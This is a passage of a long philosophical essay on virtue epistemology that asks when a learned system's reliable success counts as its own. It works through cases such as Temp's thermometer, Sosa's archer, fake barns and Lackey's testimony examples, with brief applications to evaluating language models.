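# Is a learned system's reliable competence its own achievement?

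## Why is reliable success not always a system's own?

Virtue epistemology is a family of theories which hold that someone who knows a thing has got it right through her own intellectual abilities. A strong swimmer similarly reaches the far bank through her own ability, whereas a weak one may get there only because the current carried him. The same distinction matters for any learned system, meaning a person, animal or machine that owes its way of doing a task to experience or training. Such systems rarely become reliable alone, since teachers train them, engineers build them, tools assist them, and some environments make their tasks easier. When a learned system succeeds reliably, what makes the success its own? Philosophers of mind and of moral character have faced versions of this question, as have researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI).

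In *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis*, Pritchard (2010) imagines a man called Temp who uses a thermometer to tell how warm a room is. The thermometer is broken and its reading varies randomly within a certain range, but Temp has no reason to suspect this. A hidden helper controls the heating, and whenever Temp consults the thermometer, the helper brings the room to the temperature it shows, so Temp is right every time.

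Temp is reliable in the sense that he succeeds in a high share of cases across a certain range of conditions. Outside that range, such as on a day when the helper stays at home, he is no more accurate than the broken thermometer. A system's setting is everything outside it that bears on its success, including tools, helpers and regularities in the environment, so the helper is part of Temp's setting. Pritchard concludes that Temp does not know the temperature, because his being right is the helper's work. A working thermometer's reading changes to match the room's temperature, but here the helper changes the room's temperature to match the reading, so Temp would have been right whatever number the thermometer had shown.

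Luck does not explain why Temp's reliable success is not his own. Carter, in *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, gives an example of how luck ordinarily undermines a claim to knowledge. Steff wants to know whether it will rain in a week's time, so she shakes a snow globe, reads an answer in the pattern of the flakes, and happens to be right. Her belief is what philosophers call veritically lucky, meaning that in a wide range of situations close to the actual one, the same way of forming the belief leads to a false one. Beliefs that are not lucky in this way are called safe. Other kinds of luck are compatible with knowledge. Carter's Emma learns an obscure fact about Napoleon from an excellent professor only because a computer glitch put her in his class. She is lucky to have learned the fact, but given how she learned it, she was unlikely to get it wrong. Temp's beliefs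 are also safe, because the helper never fails him.

Carter therefore distinguishes two constraints on knowledge. An anti-luck constraint rules out veritic luck. An ability constraint, based on what is called the ability intuition, requires that the knower get to the truth as a result of exercising her cognitive abilities. Leading virtue epistemologists Ernest Sosa and John Greco both accept the ability constraint, though they disagree about how ability and success have to connect. Steff fails both constraints, while Temp fails only the ability constraint.

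Pritchard denies that Temp has knowledge, but Temp does use a modest skill in reading the dial. If he mistook 18 for 13, he would be wrong about the room's temperature despite the helper. The philosopher Christoph Kelp has argued that Pritchard's theory should grant Temp knowledge, since it requires only that a success be the product of ability, and that this counts against the theory. Hudson agrees in *Saving Pritchard's anti-luck virtue epistemology* (2014) and finds weaknesses in three arguments that Pritchard gives for denying Temp knowledge. Hudson concludes that Pritchard needs a further requirement, but admits that this requirement is controversial.

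Requiring only that some ability was involved is too weak a test. Temp's skill explains why his belief matches the dial, but not why the dial matches the room, and the truth of his belief depends on both. One difficulty is that the owner of a working thermometer doesn't explain why her dial matches the room either; the manufacturer does. But her thermometer's readings depend on the temperature and Temp's don't, so when she responds to the reading, she is indirectly responding to the room.

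### A source inside the skin

Temp's helper is outside him, but Pritchard's other character, Alvin, suggests that a success can fail to be someone's own even without outside help. Alvin has a brain lesion that causes him to form correct beliefs about sums. No one assists him, and he would do as well anywhere. Yet the answers seem merely to happen to him. A slightly different lesion might have given him wrong answers, and nothing else in his thinking would have reflected the difference. The same verdict applies to a brain in a vat that a computer feeds only truths.

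Carter discusses a related older case, in which a device implants in a man only correct beliefs about the current temperature. Carter writes that this man no more exercises an ability to find the truth than he would exercise an ability to attract lightning if a demon struck him with it every 25 December for its own amusement. Carter's reason is that the man has no voluntary control over how his beliefs arise, and is not even aware of how they do. As stated, this reason is too strong, because it would also exclude sight, which is most people's model of a cognitive ability. People do not choose what they see when they open their eyes, and few could describe how light leads to belief. They can decide to look, however, and that may be enough control for Carter's argument.

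Temp and Alvin both seem to lack competence, which is a disposition, based in the system itself, to succeed at a task under suitable conditions. Linguists and psychologists contrast competence with performance, which is what the system does on a given occasion. The contrast comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics, and van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models (AI systems that have learned from large bodies of text) in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. Their example from psychology is a child who fails a false-belief test, which checks whether she understands that other people can believe untrue things, because the wording of the question confuses her. She may be competent and still perform badly. Similarly, if a language model cannot answer in the format a test requires, the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still reveal its competence.

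The textbook's warning also applies in reverse, because one pass does not establish a capacity. Repeated passes in one setting do not establish it either, as Temp would pass a thousand tests in a row in that room. An examiner would have to change the setting to expose his reliance on the helper, by sending the helper home or giving Temp another thermometer. This is a good method, and much of the testing of learned systems relies on it, but it would not work on Alvin. His success comes from his lesion, which goes wherever he goes, so his record would hold up in every setting. If Alvin's sums are not his own achievement, the reason has to lie in how the lesion relates to the rest of him.

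### Integration

Virtue epistemologists appeal to cognitive character, the more or less stable set of abilities and habits through which someone forms beliefs, such as sight, memory, reasoning and acquired expertise. A process can occur in a person's head without being part of her cognitive character. It becomes part of that character only by joining with her other processes in the right way, which is called cognitive integration. Pritchard's ability condition requires that a belief come from a reliable process, and that the process belong to the knower's cognitive character closely enough for her success to be creditable to her to a significant degree.

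An imagined chicken sexer illustrates integration. She can tell male chicks from female ones with great accuracy but has no idea how she does it. Epistemologists have long argued about whether she has knowledge, but nobody thinks her ability is foreign to her. It works together with what she sees and with what she believes about chicks in general. If she felt certain that two chicks differed in sex while she saw no difference between them, the example would lose most of its appeal. Alvin's ability lacks this integration from the start. His sums come to him without any connection to the rest of his arithmetic, and nothing would stop him from accepting a wrong one.

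Pritchard allows that Temp and Alvin could come to own their reliability, and he says that knowing its source would be enough. This is persuasive for Alvin. Suppose a neurologist shows him the scan, and he checks a few hundred of his sums against a calculator. He then relies on the lesion roughly as an engineer relies on a gauge she has calibrated, and he would stop relying on it if the checks began to come out badly. The result is odder for Temp. Once he knows about the helper, he has good grounds for treating the dial as showing how warm the room is about to be. But the helper still does all the matching of the room to the dial, so Temp's competence is more like that of a man who can pick a dependable assistant than that of a man who can tell how warm a room is.

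On Pritchard's account, knowing the source of one's reliability is sufficient for ability, but it would be a mistake to make it necessary too. An infant who recognises her mother's face has no view about why she gets it right, and a dog on a scent trail knows nothing about its nose. Most adults could not say what makes their memory for faces any good. The requirement would therefore deny that infants and animals have abilities, and it would rule out some adult abilities as well. van Duijn and colleagues mention the term "anthropocentric bias" for one form of this mistake, which includes holding machines to standards that people do not meet either. Riggs (2009), in *Two problems of easy credit*, also resists the requirement. He considers the worry that someone born with a piece of knowledge could never reflect on its origin and so could never appreciate that it was reliable. He replies that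 this would matter only on a strong form of internalism. Internalists hold that whatever supports a belief must be open to the believer's own reflection, and a theory that treats knowledge as creditable success need not be internalist.

Infants and animals must therefore integrate their abilities through something weaker than the understanding the informed Alvin has, probably responsiveness to correction. An infant who reaches for a toy and misses will reach a little differently the next time, and a dog that loses a trail searches until it picks up the scent again. In both cases, one process adjusts to the output of others without the infant or dog having to think about it. Alvin's lesion does not adjust to anything. If this reading of integration is right, integration comes in degrees, and researchers could look for it in a trained network without first settling whether the network reflects.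 The reading also explains why Pritchard's condition works in the cases where it does, since someone who knows why he is reliable also knows when to stop trusting himself.

### Credit without praise

Saying that Temp deserves no credit can be mistaken for withholding praise, because "credit" has two senses. Riggs distinguishes them in reply to critics, including Jennifer Lackey, who had objected that some knowledge comes too easily for the knower to deserve credit for it. To credit a person with an outcome can mean praising her for it, or only attributing it to her as an agent, as something she did. When Riggs puts on his brown shoes instead of his black ones, no one would praise or blame him for it, but the choice is his. Similarly, a chess Grand Master plays to win against his nine-year-old child, who learned the game that day. He wins without paying much attention, and the win is his,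 though hardly admirable.

The question about Temp and Alvin concerns credit as attributability. In Temp's case, it is whether his being right about the temperature is something he did, not whether he deserves praise for it. Even a trivial success can be attributable in this sense. Virtue epistemologists commonly use "achievement" broadly, for any success that comes about through competence. Some philosophers also require difficulty, so they would have to say that the Grand Master's win was his own but not an achievement.

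Riggs treats attributability as the opposite of luck, so the more an outcome is a matter of luck for someone, the less it is attributable to her. Besides veritic luck, he recognises what he calls accidentality, which is present when an agent did not mean to bring the outcome about. He does not require a conscious intention at the time. A good driver in an emergency reacts properly before she has had time to think, yet avoiding the crash is still attributable to her. If an intention is needed, it can lie far back, in the practice that gave her the reflex. Riggs is not convinced that every attributable action has an intention somewhere in its history. This matters for learned systems, which do most of what they do well out of something like habit.

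Temp is an awkward case for this account. His beliefs are safe, so he is not veritically lucky, and he means to get the temperature right. Judged by luck alone, his success should be his own. But Riggs concedes in a footnote that some events, such as the sunrise, are neither lucky for us nor attributable to us. Temp's true beliefs seem to be of this kind, because they are dependable but not his doing, so credit must require more than the absence of luck.

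Riggs's account of innate knowledge has a similar gap. Lackey had argued that if people were born with some knowledge, nobody would deserve credit for it, because it would come from natural selection, which is not an agent. Riggs answers that even an innate belief must come from some cognitive mechanism, and that since the mechanism is the knower's own, the belief can be attributed to her. This is attractive as a defence of infants and animals, but on its own it would also let us attribute to Alvin the beliefs his lesion produces, since the lesion is in his brain. Riggs's answer therefore also needs integration. The mechanism must belong to the knower's cognitive character, and its location does not settle whether it does.

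Riggs is more convincing on how much a person has to do to be responsible for an outcome. He imagines standing downstream of a child who has fallen into a fast river. He sees that the current will bring the child to his stretch of the bank, waits a moment, and lifts the child out. He has saved the child, even though the river carried the child to him. Riggs concludes that an agent must do "enough", and that it is all the better if the world makes this easy. Temp also contributes a little and leaves the rest to his surroundings, but the size of a contribution matters less than what it responds to. The man on the bank acts on what he sees of the child and the current, while Temp acts on a number that has nothing to do with the heat of the room until the helper makes the two match.

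### Who else could take the credit

A reliable success may belong wholly or partly to something other than the learned system, such as a larger system that contains it. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model, one that acts as well as answers, as a model plus a harness, the software that manages the model's memory, its tools and the repeated calls to it. The combination may have a capacity that the bare model lacks. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once explicit steps of reasoning and verification were in place. It would be odd to credit that play to the bare model, or to deny that anything had played well. The textbook compares a harness's stored records to a notebook that its owner consults reliably, which some philosophers regard as a literal part of the owner's mind.

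Teachers and makers also have a claim to credit, and how strong it seems depends on what people are discussing. Kelp (2013), in *Extended Cognition and Robust Virtue Epistemology*, describes Sissi, a baggage inspector who spots a bomb using a new type of X-ray scanner. Inspectors who see only harmless luggage lose almost half their vigilance within half an hour, so the scanner occasionally adds false images of forbidden objects. With the old scanner, Sissi would have missed the bomb. If people take the new scanner for granted and discuss what Sissi did with it, most of the credit goes to her, but more goes to the designer when they compare the two scanners. Kelp finds the same shift without a device, in an imagined case of a man with Alzheimer's disease whose memory works only because his doctor gives him a new drug. The more people focus on the doctor, the less the man's recollections seem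 like his own success.

Sissi and the patient are the same in both conversations, so a judgment about who deserves most of the credit may reflect the interests of the person making it. Riggs would ask why any one party has to get all the credit. Several parties can each have done enough to deserve it, and the same outcome can be both the doctor's doing and the patient's.

That leaves the environment, such as the river that carried the child to the bank. It can explain a success, sometimes almost entirely, but it is not an agent and cannot have done anything in the sense that credit requires. Temp would lack credit even without a helper who had a better claim to it. Suppose a wiring fault happened to tie the heating to the dial instead. Temp would be exactly as reliable as before and there would be no one else to credit, but he would still have no better claim to know how warm the room is.

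## When is a success due to competence?

Temp reads his dial correctly and is right about the temperature, but his skill at reading the dial is not why he is right. Anyone who credits successes to abilities therefore has to explain how the two must be connected. The most widely discussed explanation is Ernest Sosa's, which starts with the example of an archer.

Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, treats a belief as a performance that aims at truth, as an archer's shot aims at a target. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. If a poor tennis player's wild serve happens to be an ace, it is accurate but not adroit.

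A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. In an example from Sosa, a skilled archer releases an arrow, and a gust of wind blows it so far off course that it would miss the target altogether. A second gust then happens to blow it back, and it hits the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate, and it is adroit because the arrow left the bow at an angle and speed that would have taken it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions. But the hit is not due to the archer's skill, so the shot is not apt. On a still day, the same release would have led to the same hit, and the shot would have been apt. The two shots begin and end alike, so the difference in aptness must come from what happens in between.

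Sosa applies these terms to anything that can perform well or badly, including hearts, thermostats and bridges. He would even credit a puppet with a good performance if its limbs move well because of the state of its hinges. He does not regard the puppet as an agent, since it has no reasons for moving. This kind of credit therefore requires less than Riggs's attributability, which only agents can have. It also doesn't depend on whether the aim is good, so a murderer's shot can be excellent as a shot.

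In Sosa's theory, an apt belief is a basic kind of knowledge, which he calls animal knowledge. Something like the two gusts can also happen to beliefs. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified true belief but do not seem to know, and philosophers have invented many such cases since. In *Manifest Failure*, Turri (2011) explains how to construct them. A well-supported belief meets with bad luck that would normally make it false, and then with good luck that makes it true after all. In Pritchard's example, a farmer called Roddy sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. He is looking at a sheep-shaped object, but a real sheep happens to be standing behind it, out of his sight.

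Sosa argues that in Gettier cases, the person's competence explains why she has the belief but not why it is true. Turri agrees that competence can explain one without the other, and compares it to a carpenter's skill, which may explain why a house exists but not why it is now abandoned.

### Seat, shape and situation

A good archer will miss if she is drunk or in the dark, but she is still a good archer. Sosa accounts for this by dividing a complete competence into three parts, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates with driving. The seat is the innermost part, the skill that resides in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, and she keeps it while asleep. The shape is her condition at the time, such as being awake and sober. The situation is her surroundings, such as a dry road and enough light to see it.

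Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, describes the shape as the agent's overall intrinsic state and the situation as external circumstances. The seat and the shape are therefore in the system, but the situation is outside it, so no system contains all of its complete competence. When people call a sleeping person a good driver, they are referring only to the seat.

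Missing in a hurricane doesn't count against an archer's competence, because the conditions aren't suitable. On Sosa's view, as Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio report in *The Cake Theory of Credit*, a community's interests determine which shapes and situations are appropriate for a competence. So what counts as competence in archery depends partly on what people want from archers. But the standard is in place before any particular shot and is the same for every archer.

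Sosa requires the three parts to be present when the archer shoots, but he does not require them to be secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* entry gives the example of an archer who only by luck avoided being drugged before a competition, or whose range a strong wind narrowly missed. She might easily have failed, but she was sober, the air was still, and she hit the target through her skill, so the shot was apt. Sosa holds that belief works the same way, and that someone can know a thing even though she might easily have been wrong.

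### Choosing the shot

An archer in a competition has to shoot when his turn comes, but a hunter can choose whether to shoot. Sosa imagines a hunter who has been drinking and shoots in stormy weather. He is still just sober enough to shoot well, and the wind happens to drop as he releases the arrow, so he hits the animal through his skill. That makes the shot apt, but he should not have taken it, so it is not what Sosa calls meta-apt, or well chosen. Another hunter may weigh the risk perfectly and then miss, which makes his shot meta-apt but not apt.

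A shot is fully apt only if its aptness derives sufficiently from the agent's assessment of her chances of success, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Knowing Full Well*, the book in which Sosa developed the idea. Suppose Diana, Sosa's huntress, assesses her chances correctly but would have shot whatever she had concluded. Her skill explains the hit, but her assessment contributes nothing to it. For the shot to be fully apt, her second-order competence, her ability to tell when her archery is good enough, has to guide her archery.

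Sosa tells Marshall in *the virtue epistemologist* that the only relevant risk is the risk of failing at the attempt itself. If Diana's family is starving, she may have a good reason to try a long shot, but that does not make the shot better hunting. The number of arrows in her quiver and the chance of finding closer game do matter, because they belong to the hunt. Diana could avoid nearly all failure by shooting only at targets a foot away, but Sosa says this would be an unimpressive competence. She can go wrong both by taking shots that are too risky and by refusing shots she would have made reliably enough.

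The same distinction applies to belief. A quiz contestant who guesses wildly is trying to be right, while someone who makes a judgment is trying to be right through competence. Suspending judgment is like Diana lowering her bow. Sosa calls a fully apt judgment "knowledge full well" and ranks it above animal knowledge. But he does not require full aptness for a success to belong to someone. If he did, infants would again get no credit for recognising their mothers.

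### Three readings of "because"

Sosa defines aptness with the word "because", and Turri argues that this word makes the definition too broad. In his example, Dr Watson is competently inspecting a murder scene, but the scene is misleading, and Sherlock Holmes can see that Watson will conclude that the murderer has a limp. Holmes knows that the murderer is a Dr Hubble, who has no limp. Because Watson is working so competently, Holmes decides to make him right, and kicks Hubble hard enough to give him a permanent limp. Watson then announces that the murderer has a limp.

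Watson's belief is competent and true, and it is true because it is competent, since his competence moved Holmes to act. Yet Watson does not know that the murderer has a limp. Holmes has altered the world to fit Watson's belief, much as Temp's helper alters the room to fit the dial. Turri allows that Sosa could reply that Watson's competence did not make his belief true in the right way, but Sosa would then have to explain what the right way is.

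In the abstract of *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief* (2003), John Greco proposes that to say someone knows something is to give her credit for getting it right through her own abilities, efforts and actions, rather than through blind chance or something else. In Turri's detailed statement of the account, her abilities must be an important and necessary part of what caused her true belief, and no other factor may trump their explanatory salience, which is how far they stand out as the explanation. Abnormal things tend to stand out. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a tiger that wanders into the lobby of a Manhattan apartment building and causes a panic. The panic also depended on people's fear of tigers, but everyone would name the tiger as the cause, because fear of tigers is normal and a tiger in the lobby is not.

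Turri's own reading uses the idea of manifesting a disposition. A baby knocks a glass off a table and it breaks. Another time, a glass carafe is knocked off a table, and Turri catches it because he knows glass is fragile. Both outcomes happened because of fragility, but only the breaking manifested it. Similarly, a microwave oven normally boils water by sending microwaves through it. If a wire inside the oven catches fire and the fire boils the water instead, the water boils because someone switched the oven on, but the boiling does not manifest the oven's power to boil water. Turri proposes that someone knows a thing when her having a true belief about it manifests her cognitive competence. Sosa has also come to describe aptness in terms of manifestation.

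Philosophers distinguish a strong credit condition, which requires a success to be primarily creditable to the person's ability, from a weak one, which requires it to be creditable to her ability only to a significant degree. Greco's requirement that ability be the most salient factor is a version of the strong condition. Pritchard accepts the weak condition and adds a separate requirement that the belief be safe. In his theory, the safety requirement excludes most of the luck, whereas Greco, Turri and Sosa rely on the connection between ability and success to exclude it.

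All three accounts imply that Roddy does not know there is a sheep in the field. On Greco's account, the sheep-shaped object and the hidden sheep are abnormal, so they take precedence over Roddy's eyesight in explaining why he is right. On Turri's, the truth of Roddy's belief does not manifest his eyesight, just as the burning wire does not manifest the oven's power to boil water. On Pritchard's, the belief is unsafe because the real sheep could have wandered off and Roddy would still have believed there was one in the field.

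The example is harder for Pritchard if a neighbour keeps a sheep tied up behind the object day and night. Roddy's belief is then safe, but he still seems not to know, since he has not seen the sheep or anything that depends on it. Pritchard would have to say that Roddy's success is not even significantly creditable to his eyesight. This may be true, but requiring significant credit does not explain why. Greco and Turri can give the same explanation as before, because tying up the sheep does not connect it with what Roddy sees. This is some evidence that a good account of credit must describe the connection itself, and not just add a safety condition to a weak one.

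### Barney

The accounts disagree about Barney, whom Turri and the Stanford Encyclopedia call Henry. While driving through the countryside, he stops beside a barn, sees it in good light, and correctly believes that it is a barn. He does not know that the local people have replaced nearly all the other barns in the area with convincing fakes. If he had stopped almost anywhere else, he would have mistaken a fake for a barn.

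Barney's luck is different from Roddy's. Luck intervenes between Roddy's eyesight and the truth of his belief, as the gusts do between the archer and the target. Barney sees his barn as well as anyone could, with no luck intervening, but he is lucky in his surroundings, which philosophers call environmental luck. He is most like the archer who shoots on a still day without knowing that a storm is about to reach the range.

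Pritchard thinks Barney obviously does not know, and his theory explains why: Barney's belief is unsafe. But Pritchard accepts that Barney is right because of his perceptual ability, and he uses the case to argue against both Sosa and Greco that success through ability is not enough for knowledge. He therefore disagrees with them about whether Barney's success is knowledge, not about whether Barney's ability produced it.

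Sosa replies that Barney has animal knowledge. Barney's belief is true because he exercised a competence in suitable conditions, and, as with the archer, it does not matter how easily the conditions could have been different. Sosa can still admit that Barney lacks secure knowledge, a level he adds in his later work. Secure knowledge requires that a person could not easily have lost her complete competence while continuing to make the same kind of judgment. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio discuss Sosa's example of Simone, a fighter pilot whose trainers often put her in a simulator without her knowing. When she is really flying and judges that there is a lake below her, she can have animal knowledge, and even reflective knowledge, but not secure knowledge, because she could easily have made the same judgment in the simulator. Barney could likewise have made his judgment in front of a fake.

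Sosa also seems to think that a person with secure knowledge deserves more credit for being right. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio object with the case of Malla, who is making a poison from ten ingredients and has to count the drops of each. The lights in her room are unreliable and sometimes dim too gradually for her to notice, which would make her miscount. This time they work, and her poison kills Saana. Malla could easily have failed, but nobody would say that the killing was any less her doing because of the lights. This is persuasive, and it applies to Barney too. The fake barns down the road may affect whether he knows, but they do not make his seeing the barn any less his own.

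Turri does not share the intuition that Barney is ignorant, and argues that Barney knows he is looking at a barn. He imagines a hooligan who drives into the same countryside to destroy a barn, happens to stop at the only real one, and destroys it with a bazooka. Turri finds it clear that the hooligan knew he was destroying a barn, which he could not have known without knowing it was a barn. If the hooligan knew, so did Barney, who looked at the same barn from the same spot. The argument is valid but will not persuade many of Turri's opponents. Someone who thinks the fakes deprive Barney of knowledge can say the same of the hooligan, and add that he destroyed a barn intentionally without knowing it was one.

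Experiments give Turri and Sosa some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that non-philosophers overwhelmingly say that people in fake-barn cases know. This undermines Pritchard's claim that Barney's ignorance is obvious, but it is weaker evidence that Barney's belief is competent. In other experiments, on perception and memory, participants attributed knowledge about 80 per cent of the time, whether the believer was right nine times in ten or once in ten. If ordinary judgments about knowledge are that insensitive to reliability, they may not be judgments about competence.

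For readers who still think that Barney does not know, Turri offers several ways to change his theory. One is to require that competence manifest itself in normal conditions. Turri doubts this, because Tiger Woods's US Open win manifested his skill even though he had a damaged knee and a fractured leg. Another is to say that knowledge requires the safety of a success to manifest competence too, just as overwhelming an opponent takes more than beating him. Barney would then not know, but his being right would still manifest his eyesight.

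Turri also mentions a reply, which he credits to Greco, that Barney cannot tell barns from other things in an area full of fakes, so he has no such ability to exercise there. This is the only reply here that denies Barney the ability itself. But whether he has it depends on how large an area we consider. He can tell barns from other things in the field where he has stopped and across the nation as a whole, but not across the surrounding area. His eyes and training are the same in all three cases. Greco's reply is reasonable if people want to know whether to trust Barney as a guide to the area, but it does not show that his ability failed to produce this success.

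### Salience and the person asking

On Greco's account, whether a success is due to competence depends on who wants the explanation. After a car crash, the police may blame the driver's speed while city planners blame the traffic pattern, and Greco accepts that both can be right. He also accepts that attributions of knowledge vary in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this view has the advantage of not being an ad hoc claim about the word "know", because people's interests affect causal explanations of every kind. The entry adds that researchers have not yet tested whether the view fits the way people speak.

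The explanation of Barney's success depends on whom he is compared with. His eyesight explains why he recognised the barn when his short-sighted passenger did not, but where he stopped explains why he was right when a dozen other drivers on the same road were wrong. The same thing can happen with Roddy, where it might seem less acceptable because his case is less disputed than Barney's. Suppose Roddy's short-sighted brother stood beside him, saw only a blur, and formed no belief. If someone who already takes the hidden sheep for granted asks why Roddy has a true belief about the field and his brother does not, the salient difference is Roddy's eyesight. Yet Roddy still does not know that there is a sheep in the field.

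Greco could answer that the hidden sheep is so abnormal that it ought to stand out no matter what anyone is asking. He would then need a rule, independent of the interests of the person asking, for when abnormality outweighs those interests. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio raise a related worry about morality. If salience settled credit in general, whether someone deserved praise for doing the right thing would depend on which part of the explanation stood out to the person judging her. They find this hard to accept, and it is hard to accept about competence too. Kelp's baggage inspector seemed to deserve more or less credit as the conversation changed, even though her inspection stayed the same.

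Greco later loosened his requirement. Because of cases of testimony, in which the speaker is mostly responsible for the hearer's success, he came to require only that a person's abilities be "appropriately involved" in her success. Turri agrees but thinks this leaves open when abilities are appropriately involved, since Roddy's abilities are involved too. He suggests that they are appropriately involved when the success manifests them.

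### Manifestation without a definition

Whether this helps depends on whether anyone can say what manifestation is. Turri leaves it undefined, as a primitive notion, and relies on people's ability to recognise it in ordinary cases. For example, the baseball player Albert Pujols hit many home runs because of his power. Pitchers also often chose to let him walk to first base because of his power, since they preferred that to risking a home run. Anyone who understands the game can see that only the home runs manifested his power.

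A critic may suspect that Turri's explanation is circular. Turri says that Roddy's success is not due to his competence because the success does not manifest that competence. If asked why it does not, he cannot answer that the success is not due to the competence in the right way, because that is what he set out to explain.

Sosa's three parts of competence do not remove the difficulty on their own. An archer with the right seat, in the right shape and situation, would hit the target if she tried. That is what it is to have the competence, but it leaves open whether a particular hit came about through it. Requiring normal conditions does not help either, since Turri points out that Watson was working in an environment normal for his competence. Excluding all interventions would rule out too much, because an archer's hit is still hers if a friend intervenes by putting up a windbreak just in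 time. To separate the windbreak from the second gust, one has to say that the windbreak allows her skill to produce the hit, while the gust produces it in place of her skill. This is close to saying that only the hit with the windbreak manifests her skill.

Sosa may not need a definition. Gómez-Alonso's *Against a Nomic Virtue Epistemology* describes Sosa's method as "metaphysical analysis", which aims to explain what knowledge consists in. Such an explanation can be informative even if it uses a notion that no one can define in simpler terms. People understood that glass breaks because it is fragile long before they had theories of knowledge, so they learn something when told that knowledge stands to competence as breaking stands to fragility. But an undefined notion gives little help where people disagree about how to apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, for example, that some philosophers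 deny that Barney's belief is apt, and the comparison with glass doesn't show that they are wrong.

Another problem is that people often say one success is more due to skill than another, but a glass's breaking either manifests its fragility or does not. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio discuss Gwen Bradford's suggestion that a success manifests a competence to the degree that the competence is responsible for it. They reply that this reverses the intended explanation, since manifestation was supposed to explain responsibility. Sosa once proposed that a shot is more apt if it manifests a more reliable competence. But if two archers both hit the target at noon, the one who shoots better at night does not deserve more credit for her noon shot.

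Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio suggest starting with whatever dispositions a person manifests in an attempt, without assuming that these are dispositions to succeed. They then ask whether some generalisation connects those dispositions with success across a range of conditions and explains why this attempt succeeded. A generalisation connects an archer's good release with a hit on ordinary days, but none connects it with a hit that happens because one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. This approach allows for degrees, since some generalisations hold across more conditions than others.

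In another version of Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio's proposal, the relevant conditions are normal ones. Barney would then get credit, because things that look like barns normally are barns. But things that look like sheep normally are sheep, so Roddy might seem to get credit too. To exclude him, the proposal has to consider how the success came about, and it is not normal to be right that there is a sheep because a real one is hidden behind something that looks like one. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio include such a qualification and admit that their suggestions are vague. The qualification raises a narrower form of the difficulty with Sosa's "because", since the proposal now has to specify which features two successes must share to count as coming about in the same way.

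## Whose success is it when the information comes from others?

Roddy and Barney form their beliefs by looking, but people learn much of what they know from others. Philosophers call this testimony, whether it comes from a remark in the street, a line in a textbook or evidence in court. Testimony is awkward for the view that knowledge is success through the knower's own ability, because the speaker is often the one whose ability led to the truth.

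Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, gives the example of Morris, who has just arrived at the train station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult he sees for directions. She has lived in Chicago all her life and tells him that the tower is two blocks east. Morris believes her without hesitation, and he is right. Lackey thinks he clearly knows where the tower is. But the passerby's familiarity with the city explains why he is right, and hardly anything about Morris does.

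Lackey argues against the Credit View of Knowledge, which says that anyone who knows something deserves credit for believing it truly. Its defenders need a notion of credit that excludes people in Gettier cases, since the lack of credit is supposed to explain why those people lack knowledge. Lackey argues that a notion strict enough to exclude them will also exclude Morris, who has knowledge but does less than many of them to reach a true belief. If the defenders relax the notion until Morris qualifies, the people in Gettier cases will qualify too, and a lack of credit can no longer explain why they lack knowledge.

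Lackey's main Gettier case is Fiona, who, like Barney, is looking at the only real barn among fakes. Fiona's good eyesight explains much of why she is right, while Morris's choice of a conscious adult explains very little of why he is. Both are lucky, Fiona in which barn she looks at and Morris in which passerby he asks. The only difference Lackey finds in their luck is that Morris's surroundings are better suited to forming true beliefs, which she says has nothing to do with either person's efforts or faculties.

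This version of the dilemma is weaker if Barney's seeing the barn is his own success. A defender can then credit both Fiona and Morris, and either accept, as Sosa does, that Fiona knows or find another reason to deny it. Lackey objects that someone who cannot tell a Siberian Husky from an Alaskan Malamute does not know that the dog next door is a Husky, even if it is one. But Fiona can still deserve credit even if Lackey is right about knowledge. Cases like Roddy's are harder for the Credit View, because almost no one wants to credit him with being right, and defenders have to explain what Morris has that he lacks.

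### What the visitor does

Some defenders begin by questioning whether Morris knows. Lackey quotes Riggs, who is surprised that anyone would grant knowledge to a man who picks a stranger at random and believes whatever she says. Greco requires that the hearer be a reliable receiver of testimony, able to tell good sources from bad ones. According to Ólafsson's *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission* (2025), Greco considers the example underdescribed. Morris gets both knowledge and credit if he would have avoided a drunk or someone dressed as a tourist, since that makes him a reliable receiver, but he gets neither if he would have asked and believed anyone at all.

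Lackey agrees that Morris must exercise some judgment. He would not know where the tower is if he would also have believed an obviously drunk man, or a woman who told him that the Sears Tower was in France. He also needs background beliefs, such as that people are usually reliable at giving directions. But being able to rule out France does not explain why he is right about a particular spot in Chicago.

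Greco could also require that a hearer be able to tell honest, well-informed speakers from convincing liars and ill-informed people. Lackey replies that hardly anyone can do this. If the woman in the next seat on a plane says she is Amanda, a nurse from Albuquerque, her neighbor cannot tell by looking whether she is lying. Students new to American history cannot tell when their teacher has the dates of wars slightly wrong, and many three-year-olds cannot tell a reliable preschool teacher from an unreliable one. The stricter requirement would deny all of them knowledge even when their sources are good.

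She is right to reject the stricter requirement, but the modest one may achieve more than she allows. Asking for directions is a competence suited to a city where most people who give them know the way and tell the truth. Morris has this competence and uses it where it works, even though he could not spot a plausible liar. But it is a competence to find things out by asking, so it would not help him find the tower in an empty city.

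### The brilliant pass

Greco's best-known reply, in *The Nature of Ability and the Purpose of Knowledge* (2007), uses an example from football. A player receives a brilliant pass and kicks the ball into an open net. The passer may deserve more credit than the scorer, but the scorer still deserves some. He would not deserve it if he had been looking the other way and the ball had bounced in off his head. Greco concludes that one person's outstanding performance does not cancel another's credit, as long as the second person's abilities are appropriately involved.

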